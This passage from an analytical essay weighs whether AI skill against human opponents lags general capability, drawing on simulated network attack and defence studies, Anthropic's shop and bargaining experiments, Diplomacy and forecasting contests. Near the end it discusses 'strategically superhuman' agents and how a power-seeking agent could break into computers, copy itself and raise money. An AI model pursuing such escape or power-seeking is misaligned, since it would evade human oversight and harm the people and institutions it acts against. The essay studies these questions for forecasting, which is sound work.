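Irregular also found that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This is consistent with AISI's result, because FrontierCyber's elite challenges involve particular pieces of software and hardware, while an attacker in a company network can look for the weakest of many machines.

### Networks with AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender. The defenders could close weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. Their only task was to keep the attacker away from the machines and from hidden pieces of data called flags. The table gives the results for the most effective defence on each of the first two networks, and for Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender on the others.

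| Simulated network | Attacker's result without a defender | Attacker's result with a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | All flags | No flags |
| 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence exercise, 16 machines | All 16 machines | No machines |
| Company exercise, 13 machines | 11 machines | About 6 machines, at a third of the speed |

An attacker that looked unbeatable on the undefended versions therefore often made no progress against defenders. Part of the reason may be that early security fixes made the networks harder to break into for the rest of the session. In the two smaller exercises, the defenders usually finished their first round of fixes within the first 15 minutes of a one-hour session. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of defenders reacting to what the attacker did.

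The researchers also tried a smaller model, alias2-mini, on both sides. As an attacker, it captured none of the flags on the networks where the stronger attacker had done well. As a defender of those networks, it did as well as Opus 4.6. In the company exercise, it noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but it did not change the stolen passwords and locked itself out of its own systems. It lost 11 of the 13 machines, as many as were lost with no defender. For this model at least, results as an attacker are a poor guide to results as a defender, and one network is not enough to judge how well it defends. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company behind alias2-mini, and others work for the company that supplied the larger exercises.

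Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended networks will stay useful as tests because better models will strengthen both sides. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Testing whether the two sides improve at the same rate would require several generations of attackers and defenders, playing in every combination. They do cite an earlier study of attack-and-defence competitions that found no statistically significant difference between AI attackers and AI defenders.

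Nearly all tests of newer models leave out the defender's side. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that hacking challenges measure how much AI helps attackers but not how much it helps defenders. The same research found that people without security expertise can now solve challenges that in 2025 defeated both novices and technically skilled people who had AI chatbots and eight hours to work.

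### Attacks on real organisations

Real attackers do face people who resist. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks affected organisations in several sectors, all of which had every reason to defend themselves. But none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and the NCSC was mainly concerned about speed, scale and cost.

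These incidents can't show how attackers' success rate depends on a model's time horizon, because nobody outside the attackers' groups knows how many attempts failed. The attackers also mostly use weaker models than those at the top of the trend. The NCSC attributes the rise partly to cheap open models. AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in its 2025 evaluations, and that the gap has narrowed since. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a delay of 6 to 10 months makes a horizon about 2.4 to 4.4 times shorter. Even so, attackers with these models are getting into organisations that neglect basic security, so how well the target is defended may matter more than a few doublings of the model's horizon.

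### A shopkeeper with dishonest customers

Anthropic's staff have spent months trying to trick an AI agent that sells them snacks. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in the first half of 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It chose products, set prices, emailed wholesalers and dealt with customers. The customers could adapt by trying a new story each day and seeing what worked for their colleagues. Their incentives were small, mainly discounts and free goods. They persuaded Claudius to sell metal cubes at a large loss, and the shop lost money.

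In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. The shop also opened in New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. Claudius was much better at ordinary trade with honest customers, such as finding suppliers and setting profitable prices.

Customers who tried to fool Claudius still often succeeded. In a vote to name a second AI agent, which was to manage the shop, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a particular name, and Claudius believed it. In the end, the confusion led Claudius to announce that a member of staff was now the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in. Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until someone pointed out that American law has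 banned trading onion futures since 1958.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the newer models themselves resisted better, because Anthropic changed several things at once. It gave Claudius a system for keeping track of customers, a better web browser, a record of what each item had cost, and a way to take payment before ordering anything. It also made Claudius check the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Anthropic counts this requirement among the changes that mattered most. Some of these tools block a trick without requiring any judgment. For example, a customer who has to pay in advance cannot order something expensive and then refuse to pay.

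The manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and it approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so adding a second agent as a check may not help much against a trick that works on the first.

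The opponents also changed. By the second phase, Anthropic's staff had grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, and some had moved on to other tricks, so a fall in successful haggling could mean that fewer people were haggling. To get fresh opponents, Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try both versions of the shop in their newsroom, and they too found ways to get things for free. This was a fairer comparison than the one in Anthropic's offices because the same group attacked both versions, but Anthropic gives no separate figures for each version.

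Anthropic suspects that many of the failures came from training the models to be helpful, which made Claudius behave like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, a model could understand a trick in a test and still give in to a customer who asks for a favour. A longer time horizon would then do little to protect the shop unless developers also trained the model to refuse.

The models in the experiment are also far behind current ones. METR measured a horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and at most about three hours for Sonnet 4.5. The horizon therefore doubled at most about 1.6 times between the two phases, and it has doubled nearly four more times between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Project Vend is good evidence that a better model with better tools can become much more competent at honest business while remaining easy to fool, but it gives little indication of how a model from late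 2026 would perform in the same experiment.

### Bargaining on people's behalf

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a better test of the model alone, but the opponents were not people. In December 2025, 69 employees with $100 each told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then haggled with one another for a week without human help. Two of the four parallel markets randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. The agents could change their offers in response to one another and stood to gain a better price, but the goods changed hands in only one market, where every agent was Opus.

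Opus got better deals than Haiku. It sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average item sold for about $20, so the advantage was roughly 13% of the price for sellers and 12% for buyers. Opus also completed about two more deals per person. The two models came out at nearly the same time, so release date cannot explain the advantage. But comparing one strong model with one weaker model cannot show how the advantage grows with general capability.

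Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale. The choice of model mattered much more than the owner's instructions.

The people who got worse deals did not seem to notice. They rated individual deals as almost equally fair whichever model had made them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. This also matters for contests against people, because someone who does not realise they are losing has no reason to change tactics. An advantage in bargaining might last much longer than one in a game such as Go, where both players see the result.

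Anthropic did not try to make the market adversarial. The sellers were colleagues who wanted to get rid of old belongings, and nobody lied about the goods or tried to take over someone else's agent. In Project Vend, people did use tactics like these, and the AI was much less successful. The two experiments used different models and different goods, so we can't combine them to estimate how well Opus 4.5 would bargain with a dishonest person.

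### Diplomacy and games of deception

Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, tests both bargaining and deceit. The players control countries in Europe before the First World War, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves at the same time. No promise is binding, so each player has to decide whom to trust and when to break an alliance.

In 2022, Meta's CICERO became the first AI system to play the full game of Diplomacy well against people. It played 40 games in an online league against 82 people and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Its opponents could win games and league points, and they could change their plans after every message. But they did not know that one of the players was an AI, so they could not look for weaknesses that only an AI would have.

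CICERO is now mainly of historical interest. It combined a small language model with a planning system that Meta built for Diplomacy, and it could only play that game. Its success shows that machines can negotiate well with people in a game. But like KataGo, it has no time horizon or ECI, so its success doesn't show that general capability is enough to do so.

Current general models play many games of this kind, but mostly against one another, as in Game Arena's Werewolf tournaments. A model that detects other models' lies may be worse at detecting people's, since people lie differently and can use what they know about how AI behaves. It could also be better, if models lie more convincingly than people do. Games between models don't show which is true, and nobody seems to have published a series of games in which people play several generations of general models under the same rules.

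### Opponents nobody has measured

The most important opponents for a forecast are experts with a strong motive, who work together and can spend weeks learning how a model behaves. None of these trials had such opponents. Anthropic's staff had months to learn, but they were mostly playing for fun and stood to gain only the price of a snack. The AI defenders of simulated networks had a clear task, but often only an hour to do it. CICERO's opponents were experienced players who did not know they were playing against an AI. Companies under attack often have expert teams with a great deal to lose, but they rarely publish what happened, and attackers never publish their side.

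A comparison with experts can look like a contest even when the experts aren't resisting the AI. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention an AI system that did better than nine out of ten human participants at finding weaknesses in a university network with 8,000 machines. The people were competing with the AI to attack the same network, and none of them was trying to stop it.

One reason for the gap is that these comparisons take a lot of expert time. Suppose a group of experts can trick one model in 50% of attempts and a newer one in 40%. A study would need nearly 400 independent attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each attempt takes a team a few days, that is far more than any of these projects could run. The experts would also get better with practice, so a study that tested the older model first would make the newer one look worse than it is. To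 prevent this, the study would have to split the experts randomly between the models, or have them face both in a random order without knowing which was which.

The lack of evidence is no reason to expect models to either fail or succeed against such people. In trials with weaker opponents, results vary by skill. Newer models are much better at breaking into networks and at honest trade, and Opus 4.5 bargains better than a smaller model, but evasion hardly improved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster predicting how models would do at any of these against a determined team of experts would have to guess how much each skill matters once the team has had time to adapt.

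## Is skill against opponents a separate dimension, or the same one arriving later?

GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated company network that GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed to enter, yet it was hardly any better at avoiding detection. Evasion may be a separate skill that general progress does little to improve, or it may also depend on general capability but need more of it, in which case a later model will improve at it too. Two models aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

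### Three hypotheses and how to test them

The performance of model $m$ in contest $i$ can be written as a sum:

$$A_{m,i} = \lambda_i\,G_m + \sigma_i\,S_m + \varepsilon_{m,i}$$

$G_m$ is the model's general capability, and the loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the contest depends on it. $S_m$ is a strategic component, meaning any skill against opponents beyond what general capability implies, and $\sigma_i$ is how strongly the contest depends on that skill. The last term covers luck and anything peculiar to one contest.

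The simplest hypothesis is that there is no strategic component and no delay, so results against opponents keep pace with results on fixed tasks. The lag hypothesis also has no strategic component, but a model needs $d$ more general capability to do as well against an opponent as it does on a fixed task. If the leading models gain $g$ a year, the delay is $d/g$ years. Under the separate-component hypothesis, models differ in strategic skill $S$ for reasons unrelated to general capability $G$, and $S$ grows at its own rate.

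| Hypothesis | Results in different contests, with general capability held fixed | Models released together | Trend over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same factor, no delay | Uncorrelated | The more capable model usually wins | Contest results keep pace with fixed tasks |
| Same factor, steady lag | Uncorrelated | The more capable model usually wins | Contest results follow the same path, a fixed time later |
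| Separate component | Positively correlated | Some models beat their capability score in one contest after another | The delay grows or shrinks |

Subtracting the same $d$ from every model's score doesn't change the correlations across models, so researchers can't use those correlations to detect a steady lag. They would have to record when models match human experts at a task without an opponent, and when models match them at the same task with one.

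Correlations between contests can reveal a component separate from general capability. Suppose that general capability accounts for 64% of the variance in each of two contests, across models from several years. If the other 36% is luck and quirks specific to each contest, results in the two contests correlate at 0.64, and the correlation vanishes once general capability is held fixed. If 16% instead comes from a strategic component that both contests share, and only 20% from luck and quirks, the results correlate at 0.80, and the partial correlation with general capability held fixed is 0.16/0.36, or 0.44.

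The difference is clearer among models of the same age. If general capability varies only a quarter as much among them, results in the two contests correlate at 0.31 without a strategic component and at 0.62 with one.

A study would need nearly 40 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.44. Game Arena has rated 39, but many are successive versions of the same developer's models, so they provide less information than 39 unrelated models would. The study would also need a good measure of general capability. Shadarevian and colleagues found a partial correlation of 0.90 between two sets of games, but this can't settle the question because they used a poll of user preferences to measure general capability.

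Their betting games do give some evidence on whether strategic skill splits into many smaller skills. In 41 of the 47 pairs of models that met, the higher-ranked model came out ahead, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. One factor explained 38% of the variation in which games each model was relatively good at, and it mostly separated games in which strong models pull further ahead from games in which they don't. Once the researchers removed this factor, no two models had significantly similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses. The data are noisy enough that weak patterns could go undetected, but there is no sign that these models have several distinct styles of betting. This result is equally consistent with a single strategic component and with general capability.

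A delay could also arise because developers train models on mathematics and coding first and turn to contests a year later. The field would then show a lag, but a new model would do better against opponents than an older model with the same benchmark scores. If the extra capability $d$ were the only cause, the two would do equally well. Comparing a small new model with a large old one that has the same ECI would be a good test, and it would need no human opponents. For the six models with both a time horizon and a Game Arena rating, release order predicted the ratings better than horizon did, which slightly favours the explanation based on training.

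### How long would a lag be?

Suppose an opponent makes every task as hard for a model as an unopposed task eight times as long. A model with a 40-hour horizon would then succeed half the time at opposed tasks that take an expert five hours. If the multiplier is $k$ and horizons double every $T$ months, the delay is

$$\text{lag} = T \log_2 k$$

An eightfold multiplier is three doublings. Those take 10.8 months at the 3.6-month doubling time from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, or 21 months at the original seven-month doubling time. Faster progress therefore shortens the delay, even if opponents are as much of an obstacle as before.

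Nobody has measured $k$ for any realistic contest, so the eight is only an illustration. The nearest evidence comes from fields without opponents. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's driver-assistance software. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning but were growing at a similar rate, which is the pattern expected from a steady lag. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months at the four-month doubling time of that period. METR put the delay at about two years.

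Tesla's software, however, improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year, while horizons on METR's own tasks doubled about three times a year. At those rates, driving falls another 2.4 doublings behind each year, which adds almost ten months to the lag. Anyone who had measured the lag once and assumed it was fixed would have predicted capable self-driving far too early. METR considers the individual results noisy and had to use a different method for driving.

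Even a lag that looks steady can end abruptly. In OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its designers examined. Fixing the clicking might remove much of the two-year delay at once, with no change in general capability.

The simple formula also fails if opponents hinder the AI more on longer tasks. For example, the multiplier might be 8 for a one-hour task and double whenever the task doubles in length.

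| Length of task without an opponent | Multiplier | Horizon needed with an opponent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 8 hours | 10.8 months |
| 2 hours | 16 | 32 hours | 14.4 months |
| 4 hours | 32 | 128 hours | 18.0 months |
| 8 hours | 64 | 512 hours | 21.6 months |

The ordinary horizon must now double twice for each doubling in the length of tasks AI systems can complete against opponents, so each of those doublings takes 7.2 months instead of 3.6. A forecaster who measured the delay on one-hour tasks and assumed it was the same for eight-hour tasks would predict success on the longer tasks about 11 months too early.

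A growing multiplier is quite plausible, because the risk of detection builds up over a long attack. If there is a 10% chance each hour of an alert that ends the attack, even a technically perfect attacker's chance of success falls below 50% after about 6.6 hours, so no time horizon would be long enough to give it a 50% chance in an eight-hour attack. Outside contests, Naam found a gap between benchmark horizons and real work inside OpenAI, and that gap was also growing.

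Opponents who improve have a similar effect. If better defences double the multiplier every 7.2 months, they cancel half of the attacker's progress, so the horizon against defenders also doubles every 7.2 months. If the multiplier doubles every 3.6 months, that horizon does not grow, even while the same models keep setting records on fixed tasks. A fixed lag is therefore most plausible against opponents who stay the same, such as people working without AI on tasks of one length.

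Even then, the delay from an eightfold multiplier would depend on the task's original length. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. An opponent who made a 3-minute task as hard as a 24-minute one would therefore hardly delay a model, but making a one-hour task as hard as an eight-hour one would delay it a lot.

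Errors in the horizons themselves matter less. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, which would bring predicted dates forward by one to two months. He could not test whether METR's better experts had attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the long tasks are longer than their recorded times suggest, and horizons have probably been doubling faster than METR's data imply.

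### Why skill against people may be harder to train

Skill against opponents may lag behind other skills, or be a separate component, because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs feedback that is clear, quick and easy to obtain, and contests with people seldom provide it.

The time required is a serious obstacle by itself. A million one-hour negotiations with people would take 500 years of full-time work, while a program can check a million answers to mathematics problems in an afternoon. Long contests also produce little useful feedback per attempt. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made this argument in 2022 about long-term planning in general. If every step has a 10% chance of an irreversible error, 35% of ten-step attempts finish without one but only 0.5% of fifty-step attempts do, which leaves a model few successes to learn from on the longer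 task.

A game-playing program can return to an earlier position and try a different move to learn whether the original one was a mistake. A negotiator cannot retry an offer this way because the other person remembers the first one. People also change their behaviour in response to the model, so older feedback can become misleading. For example, a tactic that earned a reward in March may fail in June because customers have warned one another about it.

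Benchmarks may hide this problem. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to improve on with reinforcement learning. If so, the skills that are easiest to measure are also the easiest to train, and skills that are hard to train may be missing from the general capability factor.

Self-play is the best reply to this argument. When a model plays against a copy of itself, every game ends with a result, the opponent is always about equally strong, and neither player gets tired or has to be paid. KataGo became far stronger than any human this way. A similar method can work for attacks on simulated networks, because a program can check whether the attacker got the hidden data and a second model can play the administrator.

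How well skill learned through self-play transfers to playing against people depends on the contest. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a model that learns an equilibrium strategy by playing copies of itself will also avoid losing to people on average, however strangely they play. But self-play can fall well short of an equilibrium strategy, as KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups of stones shows.

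Self-play offers no such guarantee in bargaining. Two copies of a negotiator might learn that whoever speaks first gets 70% of the profit. They would agree quickly every time and score well in training, but many people would walk away from a 70–30 split. Language models could play a wider range of customers, but the negotiator would then be learning from the models' predictions of how people behave. Self-play will therefore probably improve skill at poker and network attacks long before it does much for diplomacy.

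If developers use self-play, skill against opponents could improve suddenly while benchmark scores hardly change. The rise in chess rating from 50 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1,315 for Claude Fable 5.2, about nine months later, may be an example, though outsiders don't know whether Anthropic trained the later model on chess. A separate component can grow quickly enough to catch up with general capability or overtake it.

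### Forecasting, where the gap closed

Forecasting tests judgment about uncertain events, and feedback on a new forecast can take months. AI systems used to be much worse at it than the best people. The forecasting site Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots, programs that Metaculus and outside developers build around language models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the professionals' lead in points per question.

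| Period | Professionals' lead | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The lead fell from 20 points to 0.26 in about a year. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the summer one 93.5% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark that compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy.

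Professional forecasters' lead over AI grew before it disappeared. Between late 2024 and mid-2025, the lead more than doubled, even though the time horizon of leading models rose from about 20 minutes to two hours. Someone extrapolating in the summer of 2025 would have concluded that forecasting was a separate skill in which AI was falling behind. Each period had different questions and bots, so part of the rise and fall is probably noise. Even so, six months of growth in a gap is weak evidence that the gap will last.

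Professionals took the top four places in the summer ranking, ahead of every individual bot, and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Bots also vary a lot. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so choosing which bots to include made more than half as much difference as the past year's progress.

Forecasting is competitive because people judge forecasters against one another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that raw accuracy means little, since even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise. But this kind of forecasting is not adversarial. A professional who wants to beat a bot can't make a company miss its sales target or hide the relevant news from the bot, so the bot's accuracy would be the same if no professional took part.

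If the bot bet on the same questions in a prediction market, other traders would choose which of its bets to accept, and they would mostly accept the ones it had priced wrongly. A bot that overestimated the chance of dramatic events would lose a few points on Metaculus, but in a market it would attract traders who specialise in profiting from such errors.

Developers can also get around the slow feedback in forecasting by asking a model about past events that happened after its training text ends and scoring the answers immediately. Records of old negotiations are much less useful for this because they don't show how the other side would have answered a different offer. The success of AI in forecasting is therefore good evidence that slow real-world results need not hold back a skill for long, but much weaker evidence about skills that depend on how people react.

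### Intelligence and strategic play in people

People offer a comparison, since they also have a general factor of intelligence and play games against one another. *The Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 19 studies. Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in skill. Correlations with memory and processing speed were about the same. The correlation with fluid reasoning was higher among unranked players (0.32) than among ranked ones (0.14).

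*Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium* (Gill and Prowse, 2016) studies a game in which the best move depends entirely on what others do. Players repeatedly pick a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a given fraction of the group's average, such as 70%. At 70%, a player who expects the others to average 50 should pick 35, and one who expects the others to pick 35 should pick about 25. If everyone follows this reasoning to its end, they all pick zero.

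People with higher scores on a reasoning test picked numbers closer to zero, settled on zero more often and earned more. They also reasoned further ahead when they knew their opponents were more able, while people with lower scores did not adjust. So general intelligence seems to help people anticipate opponents as well as calculate. But among language models, Shadarevian and colleagues found no sign that reasoning about the opponent helped.

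AI models differ from one another far more than chess players do, so the weak correlation for chess does not carry over to them directly. If reasoning varied three times as much within the group but its relationship to chess skill stayed the same, a correlation of 0.24 would become about 0.60. A general factor could therefore be a poor guide to which of two leading models wins and still a good guide to progress over several years.

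Practice also differs between people and models. Some chess players have practiced for thousands of hours more than others, and those hours matter a great deal. Every copy of a model has had the same training, so the comparable differences come from what developers choose to train their models on. People also get decades of practice at bargaining, lying and spotting lies, whatever their test scores, while models learn these skills mostly by reading about them. A strategic component could easily be small among people, who have all had this practice, and large among models that have had very different amounts of it.

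### Should strategic ability be tracked on its own?

Some writers on AI risk want researchers to track "strategically superhuman" AI agents, which are better than the best groups of people at taking strategic action in the real world. This takes the skills of successful chief executives, military officers and heads of government. These writers argue that people could lose control of their future to AI only once agents reach about this level, and that the usual milestones do not measure it. For instance, an AI might automate most jobs without being able to outmanoeuvre a government.

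The milestones could also come in an unexpected order. A system that rapidly improved AI research would have to learn about people mainly from existing records, because it would develop too quickly to interact with them much. It might become superhuman at research while remaining mediocre at politics. People who make this argument don't think this is likely, but if skill with opponents has its own training requirements, a time horizon measured on software tasks could not rule it out.

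Critics object that the threshold will keep rising, because AI advisers will keep making the best human groups stronger. An agent might therefore never overtake them, however capable it becomes. Supporters accept that this could happen but doubt that it will, since an AI agent could use most of the same tools.

Another weakness of the definition is that it counts what an agent can achieve, which depends on its money, contacts and access as well as its skill. By this definition, an agent with no connection to the outside world has no strategic power, however well it plans, and giving an agent a bank account would increase its strategic power. Strategic power therefore cannot serve as a measure of $S$, though it may be the right thing to watch for safety.

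Barak and Edelman doubt that superhuman strategy would be worth much. They compare a company run by an AI with one run by a person who has AI engineers and advisers. They argue that the AI engineers would be extremely valuable because their work can be judged on its own merits. But they think an AI chief executive would have little advantage over a human one, because nobody can predict a complicated world many years ahead. They expect strategy to resemble weather forecasting, where sophisticated models beat simple averages by a wide margin for a few days but lose that advantage over longer periods.

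They also cite Swedish military entrance tests, in which men who later became chief executives or politicians scored lower than those who became doctors, lawyers or engineers. They argue that if raw reasoning were the key to leadership, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1%.

If they are right, we need neither a lag nor a separate component to explain poor results in long-term strategy. The loading $\lambda$ and the weight $\sigma$ would both be small, and luck would decide most outcomes. Better models would keep winning short contests such as poker matches but gain little in contests that last for years.

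Critics have answered most steps of the argument. Other research on the Swedish data found that more able executives run larger companies and earn more, though the effect is modest. The lower average scores may only mean that leadership also rewards other abilities, such as charm and political judgment, which an AI could have too. And an agent that wanted power wouldn't need a ten-year plan if it could break into computers, copy itself and raise money, all of which give results within days. Barak and Edelman reply that people with AI tools could defend against such attacks, so the contest would be between two improving sides.

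Part of their argument is also out of date. They wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, but it has since become a main source of progress in coding and mathematics, and models now complete tasks that take people a working week. A week is still very short compared with the life of a company, so this progress weakens their claims about training more than their claims about unpredictability.

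Unpredictability may matter less than they suggest if an agent makes many decisions. Suppose one side wins 51% of independent, equally important decisions. It has a 74% chance of being ahead after 1,000 decisions and a 98% chance after 10,000. A trading firm makes that many decisions in a day. A head of government may make only a few dozen that matter, and many of those depend on one another, so an advantage of that size would be almost impossible to notice.
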